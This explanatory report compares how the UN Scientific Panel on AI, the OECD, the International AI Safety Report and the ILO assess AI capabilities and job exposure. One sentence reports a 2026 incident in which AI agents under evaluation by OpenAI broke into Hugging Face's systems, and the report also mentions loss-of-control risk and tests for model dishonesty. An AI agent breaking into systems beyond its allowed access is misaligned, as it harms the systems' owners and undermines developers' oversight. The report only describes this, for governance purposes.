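# How Intergovernmental Bodies Assess What AI Can Do

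## Which international bodies assess AI, and what do they publish?

On 1 July 2026 a panel of forty experts published a 59-page assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) for the United Nations' 193 member governments. The UN General Assembly had appointed the panel, called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN Scientific Panel, that February. Its *Preliminary Report* covers the capabilities, opportunities and risks of AI in seven fields, from the economy to human rights. Five days after the report came out, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN meeting at which the panel has to present its work.

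Governments have three main international sources on what AI systems can do and what risks follow: the UN Scientific Panel, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the International AI Safety Report. The OECD, whose members are mostly high-income countries, published scales in June 2025 for rating AI against human abilities. A group of states called for the International AI Safety Report at a summit in 2023, and its two full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN and the OECD are intergovernmental bodies, which means that states created them and they answer to states, but the report belongs to no such organisation.

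### What an assessment is

An assessment is a published judgement on the state of knowledge, based on a review of existing evidence and its limits. In the UN General Assembly resolution that created the panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states asked for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The founding statement of the International AI Safety Report, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), similarly says that the writers would summarise the best existing research "rather than producing new material".

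These assessments mostly review existing findings, but they also involve some new work. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) added capability forecasts, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD. The OECD's experts had to design their scales before they could place any evidence on them.

Testing a model means giving a particular AI system tasks and recording what it does. This is different work from writing a scientific report, and governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England dealt with the two separately. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies as parties to the discussion on testing. The EU and 29 countries, including China, supported the plan for a scientific report.

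International bodies that assess AI depend on tests run by others. This is a weakness, because even a careful assessment of the published evidence can miss what that evidence leaves out. The UN Scientific Panel notes that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety tests themselves, and that government experts mostly receive the data that developers choose to share.

Setting a standard means fixing a rule or method that developers are supposed to follow, such as the accuracy a medical system must reach before a hospital may use it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no such power, and according to its *FAQ*, it "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

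It is harder to separate assessing AI from recommending a policy. The usual rule is that an assessment should be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, so it may inform a government's decision but may not recommend one. For example, it can report that users can strip the safeguards from a model whose files anyone can download, but it should leave the decision whether to restrict such models to governments. This rule does not apply to Guterres, who called for an international framework to manage AI risks, with independent oversight, at a summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

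The UN Scientific Panel's experts occasionally go beyond assessment and make what would ordinarily be read as recommendations. In discussing the languages and cultures that current AI systems leave out, the panel says that "proactive investment is needed". Elsewhere it suggests that a Global Fund on AI, an idea of Guterres's, may help. Both remarks are mild, and few governments would object to them.

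### The basic technical terms

The three publishers write mostly about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so. A chatbot that drafts letters, writes computer code and answers medical questions is general-purpose, while a program that only plays chess is narrow. Bengio and colleagues also count models that predict the structure of proteins and other molecules as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to related tasks such as designing new molecules.

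Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A model that counted as frontier AI at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 is far behind the leading models three years later. Two reports on "frontier AI" from different years therefore describe different systems, and a reader comparing them has to check which models each one covers.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. In the simplest kind, they write questions with known answers, put the same questions to every model and publish the share each gets right. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of doctoral-level science questions. The UN Scientific Panel reports that the best score on it rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% by 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to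 45% in 16 months.

Benchmark scores are easy to misread, so much of an assessor's work is deciding how far to rely on them. Once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, a benchmark can no longer show which is more capable. If the answers were in a model's training data, its score may reflect memory. A model can also do well on a test but badly at the job the test is meant to represent. Bengio and colleagues call this last problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

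### The three main publishers compared

The table below shows who founded each source, on what authority, who writes it and how often it appears. Its last row covers government approval. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, governments agree on each sentence of the summary for policymakers before publication, a process diplomats call line-by-line approval. Neither the UN Scientific Panel nor the International AI Safety Report has adopted this process. The OECD issued its indicators under the responsibility of its Secretary-General, and OECD (2025), the technical volume, states in its imprint that the opinions in it do not necessarily reflect the official views of member countries.

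| | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | OECD AI Capability Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | UN General Assembly | States at the 2023 Bletchley summit | OECD |
| Legal basis | Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 | A summit statement; no treaty or UN resolution | The OECD's own work, under its Secretary-General |
| Authors | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years | Over 30 writers under a chair, Yoshua Bengio | An OECD staff team and over 50 outside experts |
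| Output | A summary report, plus thematic briefs on single issues | A long report on capabilities, risks and ways to manage them | Nine five-level scales with ratings of current AI |
| Frequency | Yearly; briefs when the panel sees a need | Roughly yearly: January 2025, February 2026 | Trial ("beta") version in June 2025; full version to follow |
| Do governments approve the text? | No | No; government nominees comment and the writers decide | Not presented as the view of member governments |

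Unlike the other assessments, the International AI Safety Report has no standing organisation that owns it and no assembly to renew its mandate. States mandated it, and 29 of them, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated people to the panel that advises its chair. The secretariat, the staff who organise the work, is based at two national institutions: the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The British Crown holds the copyright in the 2026 edition. "State-mandated" therefore describes the report more accurately than "intergovernmental". The writers can work faster because they need not wait for a UN committee, but the series depends on the continued goodwill of a few governments, especially Britain's.

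The three also cover different subjects. The UN Scientific Panel has the widest brief, which includes culture, children, democracy and the environment, though the General Assembly excluded military uses of AI. The 2025 International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics in 2026 to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier and, in part, to avoid repeating the work of the new UN panel. The OECD studies how close AI has come to human performance in abilities such as language, vision and problem solving, and what this could mean for work and education.

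Several specialised bodies also assess AI within their own fields. The International Labour Organization (ILO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) study its effects on jobs, UNESCO studies its role in education, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) studies its use in communications.

These sources draw on one another a good deal. The UN Scientific Panel relies on IMF papers about work, on UNESCO for figures about teachers, and on the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the claim that AI capabilities are still advancing across key domains. The OECD contributed scenarios to that report and nominated someone for its advisory panel. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel. Agreement between two of these publications is therefore not always two independent findings, because one may have cited the other.

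### From Bletchley to the first UN report

The present arrangements took less than three years to build. They began along two tracks in 2023, one British and one at the UN.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, proposed a global expert panel on the state of AI science in late October 2023, a week before he hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. He said in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the IPCC had inspired the idea. The countries at the summit agreed on 2 November to support a report on frontier AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The UK government expected the report to inform the UN's work too. The first full edition appeared in January 2025.

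Guterres meanwhile convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts, to examine international cooperation on the technology. It finished in 2024 with a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue. The new panel, unlike the Advisory Body, does not give policy advice. At the panel's first meeting, Guterres described the earlier group's work as "policy-oriented" and the panel's as scientific, in a speech that the UN published as *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

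Member states took up both proposals in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024. The Compact committed them to a panel but did not settle how it would work, which took most of another year. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, circulating an outline in February 2025, a first draft in March and four revisions by mid-July. States disagreed, among other things, over what the Global Dialogue should produce, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). It would have produced a General Assembly resolution on AI governance in an early version and a negotiated declaration in a later one. In the final text, states settled for consultations towards "common understandings". The General Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 26 August 2025, as resolution 79/325.

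An open call for members ran from 25 September to 31 October and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. Guterres recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The Inquirer reported that the United States objected. The panel first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. It had about three months to write before the Geneva meeting, which helps explain the word "preliminary" in the title of its July report.

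The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief assesses a single event from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human supervision.) Publishing within the same season is fast for a UN body, and the panel managed it partly by releasing an unedited advance version.

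The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced when it released its preliminary report that a comprehensive one should follow in 2027. The next Global Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and a review of the Global Digital Compact is due that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The panel calls itself a standing UN mechanism, but the UN General Assembly left its long-term future open, and member states may decide at the September review whether and on what terms it continues.

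## Why would governments trust an international body to say what AI can do?

No government has to accept what an international body publishes about AI. Supporters of such bodies give five main reasons for relying on them. The bodies don't sell AI, and most countries can't evaluate frontier models themselves. Producing one shared report costs less than producing a separate one for each of 193 countries. Wide membership makes the findings easier to accept across political blocs, and some of the bodies have a long record in measurement.

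### Testing the reasons for trust

AI companies have an interest in what governments believe about their models, and they hold most of the evidence. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Leading developers now restrict some models that cross a risk threshold, but the panel points out that they set the thresholds themselves, without outside verification. It contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors check. An international body has no model to sell, so its experts have less reason to play down a danger or exaggerate an ability.

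International bodies and their experts may still have other interests. Tony Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members of the forty-person panel whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Oweke is a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He adds that industry funds much AI research, which steers it towards commercial uses and away from studying AI's effects on society. UN agencies also compete with one another for mandates and for shrinking donor funds. Even a body that sells no AI needs funding. In *Press Conference by Secretary-General António Guterres at United Nations Headquarters*, a reporter asked how a UN that was running out of money would support the panel, and Guterres replied that he was sure funding could be found.

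The second reason seems to me the strongest, because for most governments the alternative to an international assessment is not a national one.

The panel reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. The panel also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. To find out what an AI system can do, a health ministry in one of these countries can rely on the company selling it, on the American or Chinese government, or on a body in which its own government has some say.

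But a ministry that cannot test a model will have difficulty checking the panel's account of it. The findings may also apply poorly to its country, since most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data, so a government in East Africa worried about mobile-money scams in local languages learns little from a safety score in English.

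An international body saves governments from each having to review the research themselves, which takes about the same effort whether one government reads the result or 193 do. A common text also helps in negotiations, because governments that agree on the facts can spend their time on what to do about them. Guterres told the panel at its first meeting that its work should take decision-makers from "competing claims to shared facts". But any mistake in the text reaches every government that relies on it, and each government still has to adapt the findings to its own country. For instance, the panel reports that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. A labour ministry elsewhere has to work out whether its country is more like the United States or Denmark.

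Wide membership is supposed to make findings acceptable to rivals. The UN panel has two members from China, two from the United States and one from Russia, and Guterres presented it as a body that serves no country's interests. There is some evidence that this approach works. An Associated Press story in Newsday reported that 30 countries, including the United States and China, backed the first full International AI Safety Report. Within a week of the UN panel's first report, a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published an account of it, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), which noted that the report's authors came from all five UN regional groups. Still, backing a report commits a government to very little, and a university's notice is not official acceptance. The United States objected to the UN panel despite its two American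 members.

The OECD relies most on its record. In introducing its AI Capability Indicators, it calls itself "uniquely positioned to play a leading role in AI assessment", citing its public accountability and its experience comparing skills across countries. Its best-known survey, PISA, has tested 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science since 2000, and the OECD has had to make the scores comparable between countries with different languages and schools.

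Rating AI, however, differs from running PISA, where students sit a test that the OECD oversees. For the AI indicators, experts placed other people's results on a scale. The OECD's record is therefore stronger evidence of its ability to design a scale than of the accuracy of its AI ratings. The indicators, which took five years to develop, are still in beta, so they have little record of their own, and the UN panel has even less.

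### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

A government can think a report accurate and still have no use for it, or find it useful but resent how the authors were chosen. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, separate these judgements. They argue that scientific information influences decisions when its audience finds it:

- **credible**, meaning that it meets scientific and technical standards;
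- **salient**, meaning that it bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time;
- **legitimate**, meaning that the process was fair and took account of the audience's values and concerns.

Different audiences can judge the same report differently on credibility, relevance and legitimacy. The paper also argues that an assessment has to reach a minimum on each, so high credibility cannot make up for irrelevance. For example, the governments that the Global Biodiversity Assessment was meant for had little interest in the questions it covered, and they largely ignored it. The IPCC had trouble with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected that too few of their scientists were involved.

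Improving one quality can damage another. If politicians help choose the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful, but the science may look biased. Scientists who shut politicians out protect their credibility but risk answering questions that don't matter to governments. Some changes can improve more than one quality at once. Adding scientists from poorer countries, for example, can supply missing knowledge and make the process fairer.

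Cash and colleagues based this on a literature review, workshops and case studies of water management, climate forecasting, crop research and fisheries. For example, they compared how two regions handled forecasts of El Niño, the periodic Pacific warming that disrupts rainfall. In the American-affiliated Pacific islands, a forecasting centre worked closely with local water managers and emergency officials, who supplied data and explained what they needed to know. Southern Africa had no such centre. An institute in New York tried to fill part of the gap but struggled as an outsider, and farmers often received forecasts late or could not interpret them.

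*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) presents a later version of the argument. None of its cases involves AI, and case studies cannot show how much each quality matters. The framework is most useful for spotting how an assessment might fail.

According to Cash and colleagues, people who cannot judge the science go by who took part, how they worked and whether the organisation has been right before. A Turing Award winner as chair, or a list of forty experts from around the world, gives governments without technical staff something they can judge.

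### Where international organisations get their authority

States create international organisations, but the organisations can acquire influence that their founders did not plan. The political scientists Barnett and Finnemore set out to explain how in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999). They developed the argument in their book *Rules for the World* (2004), which rejects the idea that these organisations are merely instruments of states.

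An international body gets part of its authority through delegation, when states give it a task and rules for doing it. People tend to defer to officials who follow recognised rules. Expertise adds to this authority. Barnett and Finnemore argue that the World Bank has had far more influence on development policy than its share of aid money would suggest, because so many development experts worked there. An organisation also gains power when others see it as neutral, impersonal and technical, serving its members rather than its own interests.

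With this authority, officials can define the categories that others use. The UN refugee agency's definition of "refugee", for instance, strongly affects who receives protection. The OECD's experts have a weaker form of this power. They chose nine human abilities to rate AI against, and a ministry that plans its schools around those nine may pay less attention to other abilities.

Barnett and Finnemore also identify a problem with the cost-saving argument. An international organisation can narrow the knowledge gap between rich and poor states while creating a new one between itself and all of them. Their theory fits the OECD, which has a large permanent staff, better than the UN panel, whose forty experts meet mostly online. It fits the International AI Safety Report least, because no standing organisation owns the report.

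### What closer government involvement would change

The negotiations over the UN panel show how the three criteria can conflict. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The final resolution left the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to write their own rules of procedure. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, by contrast, an assembly of member states sets the rules, and governments help define the questions and approve the summaries.

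If the developing countries had prevailed, the panel would probably have gained legitimacy with them, because a government that helped choose the experts cannot easily dismiss their report as somebody else's view. But the panel's credibility would have been harder to protect. If it then softened a finding about American or Chinese companies, readers would wonder whether it did so because of new evidence or a diplomat's complaint.

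Government involvement could increase or reduce an assessment's salience. Governments know which decisions they face, so they can steer experts towards useful questions, but they also slow the work down. According to Oweke, an assessment cycle takes six to seven years at the IPCC and three at the biodiversity body. An AI report that took even three years would describe models few people still used.

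Oweke argues that the panel now has to earn its legitimacy by being open about its procedures and representing diverse views. He negotiated for the side that wanted a government link, which may influence his account. But he concedes that government approval has become harder at the IPCC as climate change has become more politicised.

### The case for scepticism

If authority depends on looking neutral, organisations have a reason to look neutral whether or not they are. Barnett and Finnemore note that UN officials spend considerable time and energy showing that they are not the instrument of any great power. This habit sometimes does serious harm. In *Rules for the World*, they argue that a culture of impartiality led the UN Secretariat to treat the Rwandan genocide as a civil war between two sides, and that the Secretariat failed to press for quick action.

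Experts writing an AI report can make a similar mistake by giving equal weight to hopes and dangers that the evidence does not support equally. However fair the experts are, they can study only the subjects that states allow. In February 2026 Guterres told reporters that he hoped the panel would clarify how AI was being used in weapons, but the General Assembly had already excluded military uses from the panel's mandate.

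Sceptics also point out that the people who know most about frontier AI work outside international bodies, at the companies or at a few national institutes with access to unreleased models. The UN Scientific Panel acknowledges part of this problem. One promising test for dishonesty examines a model's internal activity, and outside evaluators can run it on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access. A government might therefore do better to ask a national institute directly, though this option is more useful to a close ally of Britain or the United States than to a country that has no such relationship or that doubts an institute answering to a foreign government.

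A single authoritative text can also hide disagreement among its authors. The UN panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell which findings members doubted, or how many members doubted them. A minister would want to know whether the experts split 38 to 2 or 21 to 19 on the risk of losing control of AI. Authors have a reason not to disclose such splits, because opponents use them to attack a report.

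Defenders reply that both series report disagreement openly. The panel's mandate covers disagreements as well as consensus, and the UK government said that the first full International AI Safety Report highlighted areas of uncertainty and dissent. This is a good answer where studies conflict, as with the American and Danish employment figures, but a weaker one where the authors themselves disagree. The authors could fix much of this by publishing signed dissents, as judges do.

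### Whom do officials and the public trust?

There is little direct evidence on whom officials trust about AI. The closest large study is about farming and finance. In *The heart of bureaucratic power*, Liese, Herold and colleagues (2021) surveyed policy units in national ministries in 121 countries and asked how far they recognised the expert authority of nine international bureaucracies, including those of the OECD, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. About 38% of those approached replied.

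In the study, what mattered most for an organisation's expert authority was whether officials thought it was dealing effectively with global problems. Officials who saw an organisation as more impartial did not grant it more expert authority, and its perceived objectivity mattered least of all the factors considered. There were also some signs that officials deferred more when the organisation knew more than they did, which supports the argument about states without technical capacity.

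These associations may arise because officials credit results to organisations they already respect. The pattern may also not extend from farming and finance to AI. If it does, the UN panel will have difficulty gaining governments' trust, because it is not allowed to recommend policies and will struggle to point to a problem it has solved.

Surveys of the public mostly ask about regulating AI, not assessing it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. An assessment published by the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, would thus start with less trust in much of the world.

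People trust their own governments somewhat more. In the same Pew survey, a median of 55% had at least some trust in their country's ability to regulate AI, as Futurism reported. The American figure was 44%. In another survey in the AI Index, only 31% of people in the United States trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 81% in Singapore.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* found in 2025 that people trusted their chatbots but not the companies that make them. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reported more recent results from the project, in which 58% trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives. Chatbots also ranked above civil servants, and only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher. The high ranking of research institutions is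 mildly encouraging for panels of scientists, provided the public sees them as researchers and not as part of government.

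## How do the OECD and the ILO score what AI can do?

The OECD and the ILO both turn evidence about AI into scores that labour and education ministries can use. The OECD scores AI systems against human abilities, while the ILO scores occupations by estimating how far generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could carry out their tasks.

### How the OECD built its scales

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks and work out which tasks a machine could do. The OECD decided against this for its indicators because a modern economy contains tens of thousands of tasks, too many for a policymaker to follow. A single task also often needs several skills, and AI is better at some of these than at others.

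The project team had tried rating tasks first. Kalamova, an analyst on the team, describes a trial in July 2022 in which 12 experts judged how well AI could carry out 13 assignments from different occupations. The team wanted to learn what makes such judgements difficult. In a second round in September, experts instead rated AI on the separate capabilities that each of the same assignments required.

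The OECD's finished framework keeps the capabilities but not the assignments. Its nine abilities come from human psychology and together should cover the abilities people use at work. Human abilities change little over time, so the OECD expects the scales to stay meaningful after today's benchmarks become too easy.

The OECD then worked with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists to write five levels for each ability. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything a human can do with that ability. The levels in between mark the main steps from one to the other, with the steps AI has already taken below those that remain.

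All nine of the OECD's ratings came out at 2 or 3, which the OECD calls an indirect consequence of how it built the scales. A scale with past achievements at the bottom and unsolved problems at the top will place current systems in the middle whatever they can do. The descriptions of the levels are therefore more useful than the ratings for judging how far AI has come.

Ideally, the ratings would come from tests that both people and AI systems take. Many abilities have no such tests, so the OECD's experts used the available evidence, including benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems, and used their own judgement where evidence was lacking. In late 2024, 25 researchers reviewed the result. Some considered whether the nine scales covered enough, while others each checked a single scale in their own field. The team finalised the ratings that November and released the beta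 version on 3 June 2025.

| Scale | Rating (of 5) | Systems behind the rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o | Benchmarks for about 20 types of language task |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | Analysis of well-known systems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based planning and checking programs | Five to ten benchmarks for each level, plus human tests |
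| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program | Examples of individual systems |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models | Three sets of benchmark questions |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI | Analysis of how systems work |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised image-recognition systems | 120 applications; judgements on 32 component skills |
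| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in factories | 11 benchmark tasks |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and factory automation | Published research, workshops and interviews |

Metacognition means judging one's own knowledge and reasoning, for instance by recognising that a question has no known answer. Robotic intelligence means combining perception, movement and planning to act independently in the physical world, while manipulation covers only handling objects.

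The amount of evidence behind the ratings varies widely. For vision, the OECD experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half performed at level 2, three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. The experts also gathered opinions on 32 component skills, such as locating an object or following its motion, from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT. Both exercises pointed to level 3 as the highest level at which systems perform robustly.

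The rating for manipulation is based on much less evidence. Its author found 11 relevant benchmark tasks, all of which include work at the lower levels, but none of which covers levels 4 or 5 comprehensively. No standard test would show that a robot could reliably unload a dishwasher, a typical level 4 task.

### The language scale, level by level

The language scale combines six things: how well a system handles meaning, whether it works with speech as well as text, how many languages it covers, and its knowledge, reasoning and learning. Each should improve from one level to the next.

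At level 1, a system matches keywords. It handles only text in one language, contains no information about the world and learns nothing beyond the rules people write for it. A simple web search is the typical example.

A level 2 system produces grammatical sentences and can solve some basic problems. It draws its knowledge from a single body of text and works in two forms, such as speech and writing, but only in the languages with the most data. Improving it may require redesigning and retraining it. The OECD experts put Apple's Siri at the low end of this level because of its limited knowledge and reasoning.

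At level 3, a system reliably gets the meaning right when reading and writing. It draws on many bodies of text, shows some logical and social reasoning, and supports a variety of languages, including some with only modest training data. Developers can improve it by fine-tuning (further training a finished model). Scoring essays is a typical task.

Level 4 adds a proper understanding of context, knowledge on the scale of the whole web and support for languages with little written material. The typical task is dialogue. A level 5 system would understand style, tone and humour, think critically about events as they happen, learn any language from a small sample and keep learning for as long as it is in use.

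The language team started from thousands of existing tests, which researchers usually sort into about 40 types of task, such as translation and answering questions. The team sampled half of these types and looked at one or more major benchmarks in each. Performance on a type of task often corresponds to one of the five levels, but the match can shift because researchers make the tests harder as AI improves.

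Based on this evidence, the experts placed the best language models of late 2024 barely at level 3, because they had most of what that level describes. The OECD explains that the models had broad knowledge, worked in many languages and responded well to fine-tuning, but they invented facts and could not sustain careful analytical reasoning or learn from new experience as they went along.

That decision depended on the word "most". In the same publication, the OECD also gives a stricter version of the rule, under which AI rated at a level can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level. Under that version, language models that struggled with reasoning would probably have stayed at level 2. The descriptions of level 3 are also inconsistent: the full scale requires "some forms" of logical and social reasoning, but the summary table that most readers will see lists advanced reasoning.

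### Why the OECD rates only reliable performance

Both versions of the rule require a system to perform accurately and consistently, because one success shows only that a task is possible. If a model reads nine out of ten invoices correctly, an accounts office still has to check every invoice to find the errors, so the model may save little labour. The failure rate therefore matters as much as the best performance to a ministry that wants to know which jobs will change.

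For example, the experts kept vision at level 3 because the few systems they found with some level 4 abilities were not reliable enough to earn a level 4 rating.

The OECD's rule of leaving out unreliable abilities is better suited to studying employment than safety. A criminal who uses AI to break into computers still succeeds if nine attempts fail and the tenth works. An ability the OECD leaves out may therefore already matter to a security ministry, which would need to look at other evidence.

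### What the technical report added

According to the OECD's project page for *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, the technical report explaining the scales was published on 14 November 2025, five months after the scales themselves. The OECD published the 243-page report to set out the method in detail and to respond to the first comments from computer scientists and policymakers.

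The peer review found several problems, which the OECD acknowledged in June. Some abilities have far better tests than others. The scales overlap, and they do not account for groups of AI systems working together. They also compare AI with different groups of people. On the creativity scale, level 4 means matching the general population and level 5 means equalling world-class artists and inventors, but on the vision scale, level 5 means seeing as well as an ordinary person.

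Most of the OECD's solutions are still plans. It wants to add abilities, make the scales more consistent and keep a public collection of benchmarks that researchers can contribute to. It may deliberately keep some of the different human comparisons where they reflect a real difference in what is hard for AI. It also has a more ambitious plan to supply the missing tests through its own testing programme, with a first workshop in 2026 and development work from 2027.

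The technical report also contains a draft tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta release. The nine published scales describe things a system does, so an examiner can in principle test them by setting the system a task. Consciousness means having experiences, and researchers disagree about whether any behaviour could prove that a machine has them. The European Union's digital skills platform carries a summary of the OECD report that lists all ten scales as established indicators, although the tenth is only a draft.

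That summary also describes an AI Catch-Up Index, which links the ratings to data on occupations to show which human abilities AI is most likely to replace or transform. The OECD had already outlined the idea in the June report. It proposed asking people who know a job what level the job requires on each scale, using AI to extend their answers to other jobs, and then measuring the gap between what each job requires and what AI can do.

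The OECD's team used teaching as its trial case. It judged that a teacher needs level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving to adapt lessons to the needs of different pupils. AI had levels 3, 2 and 2 respectively, so it fell short by two, three and two levels. The team called these early judgements that still needed checking.

### From the ratings to a ranking of jobs

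In May 2026, *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* (OECD, 2026) introduced a fuller version under another name, the AI Capability Gap index. It compares AI with the requirements of occupations on all nine scales. A small gap means that AI is close to having the abilities an occupation needs, so the occupation is more exposed.

Office and administrative support had the smallest gap of any major group, at 0.8, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026). The gap was at or near zero for billing clerks, file clerks and data entry workers. Production jobs followed at 2.0, food preparation and serving at 2.5, and sales at 2.6. The gap was 5.8 for both legal and teaching occupations, and community and social services had the largest, at 6.4. The analysis covers about 900 occupations.

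A gap of zero does not mean the job will disappear. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the OECD presents the index as a measure of potential exposure, not a forecast of job losses. Costs, regulation and what a society is willing to hand over to machines also affect the outcome. For example, a court could keep its human clerks even if software matched every ability on their job description.

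The index is sensitive to its input ratings. InvestmentNews reports that if AI gained one level in the cognitive abilities, exposure would spread well beyond clerical work to computing, business and finance, and parts of management. The experts were unsure by about one level when they rated language, where they had to choose between 2 and 3. If they had chosen 2, the gap for clerks would probably have been larger.

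In the post *From PISA to AI*, the OECD's project team promised to update the scales in early 2026. In June 2026, the project page included the new exposure measure but no revised ratings or full version of the indicators. The latest published ratings still described the AI of November 2024, before the release of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3.

### How the ILO scores tasks

The ILO starts from job descriptions, which the OECD chose not to do. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) updates a 2023 index for which an earlier ILO team relied on GPT-4 to score the tasks. The researchers wanted more human judgement in the new version.

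The researchers sampled 2,861 of the nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's national classification of occupations. They surveyed 1,640 people working in Poland, across all the main occupational groups, about how far generative AI could automate these tasks, and collected 52,558 ratings. A smaller group of experts then compared the workers' scores with their own and discussed the differences. Finally, the researchers used the agreed scores to guide an AI model, which scored the remaining tasks and those in the international classification that the ILO uses for its statistics.

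Each task receives a score between 0 and 1. The researchers average the scores within an occupation and also look at how much they vary, because two jobs can have the same average even if AI might help a little with every task in one but take over half the tasks in the other and leave the rest untouched. Exposed occupations fall into four groups, and the top group contains jobs in which nearly all tasks score high.

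The main result is that one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. Only 3.3% of employment is in the most exposed group. That share is 4.7% for women and 2.4% for men, because more women do clerical work. In high-income countries 34% of workers have some exposure, compared with 11% in low-income countries. Most occupations still include tasks that need a person, so the researchers expect AI to change more jobs than it eliminates, and the one-in-four figure does not mean that a quarter of jobs are at risk.

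The survey comes from one country and records what workers think AI could do, which depends partly on whether they have used it. A secretary in Warsaw and one in Nairobi get the same score, even if the second works mainly on paper. Differences between countries therefore reflect how many people hold each job rather than how they do it. The OECD's occupational analysis has a similar weakness because it draws on O*NET, an American database of job characteristics.

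### Why the two methods can disagree

If engineers built a robot that could unload dishwashers and assemble parts in a cluttered workshop, the OECD's manipulation rating would rise by up to two levels, and the gap for many manual jobs would shrink. The ILO's index would not change, because it covers generative AI and not robots.

This helps explain why production workers come second in the OECD's ranking of exposure while manual jobs generally get low scores from the ILO, and the two results are compatible. A government planning to retrain office staff over the next few years can start with the ILO's task scores. The OECD's scales are more useful for deciding which abilities schools should still teach in ten years, as long as someone keeps the scales up to date.

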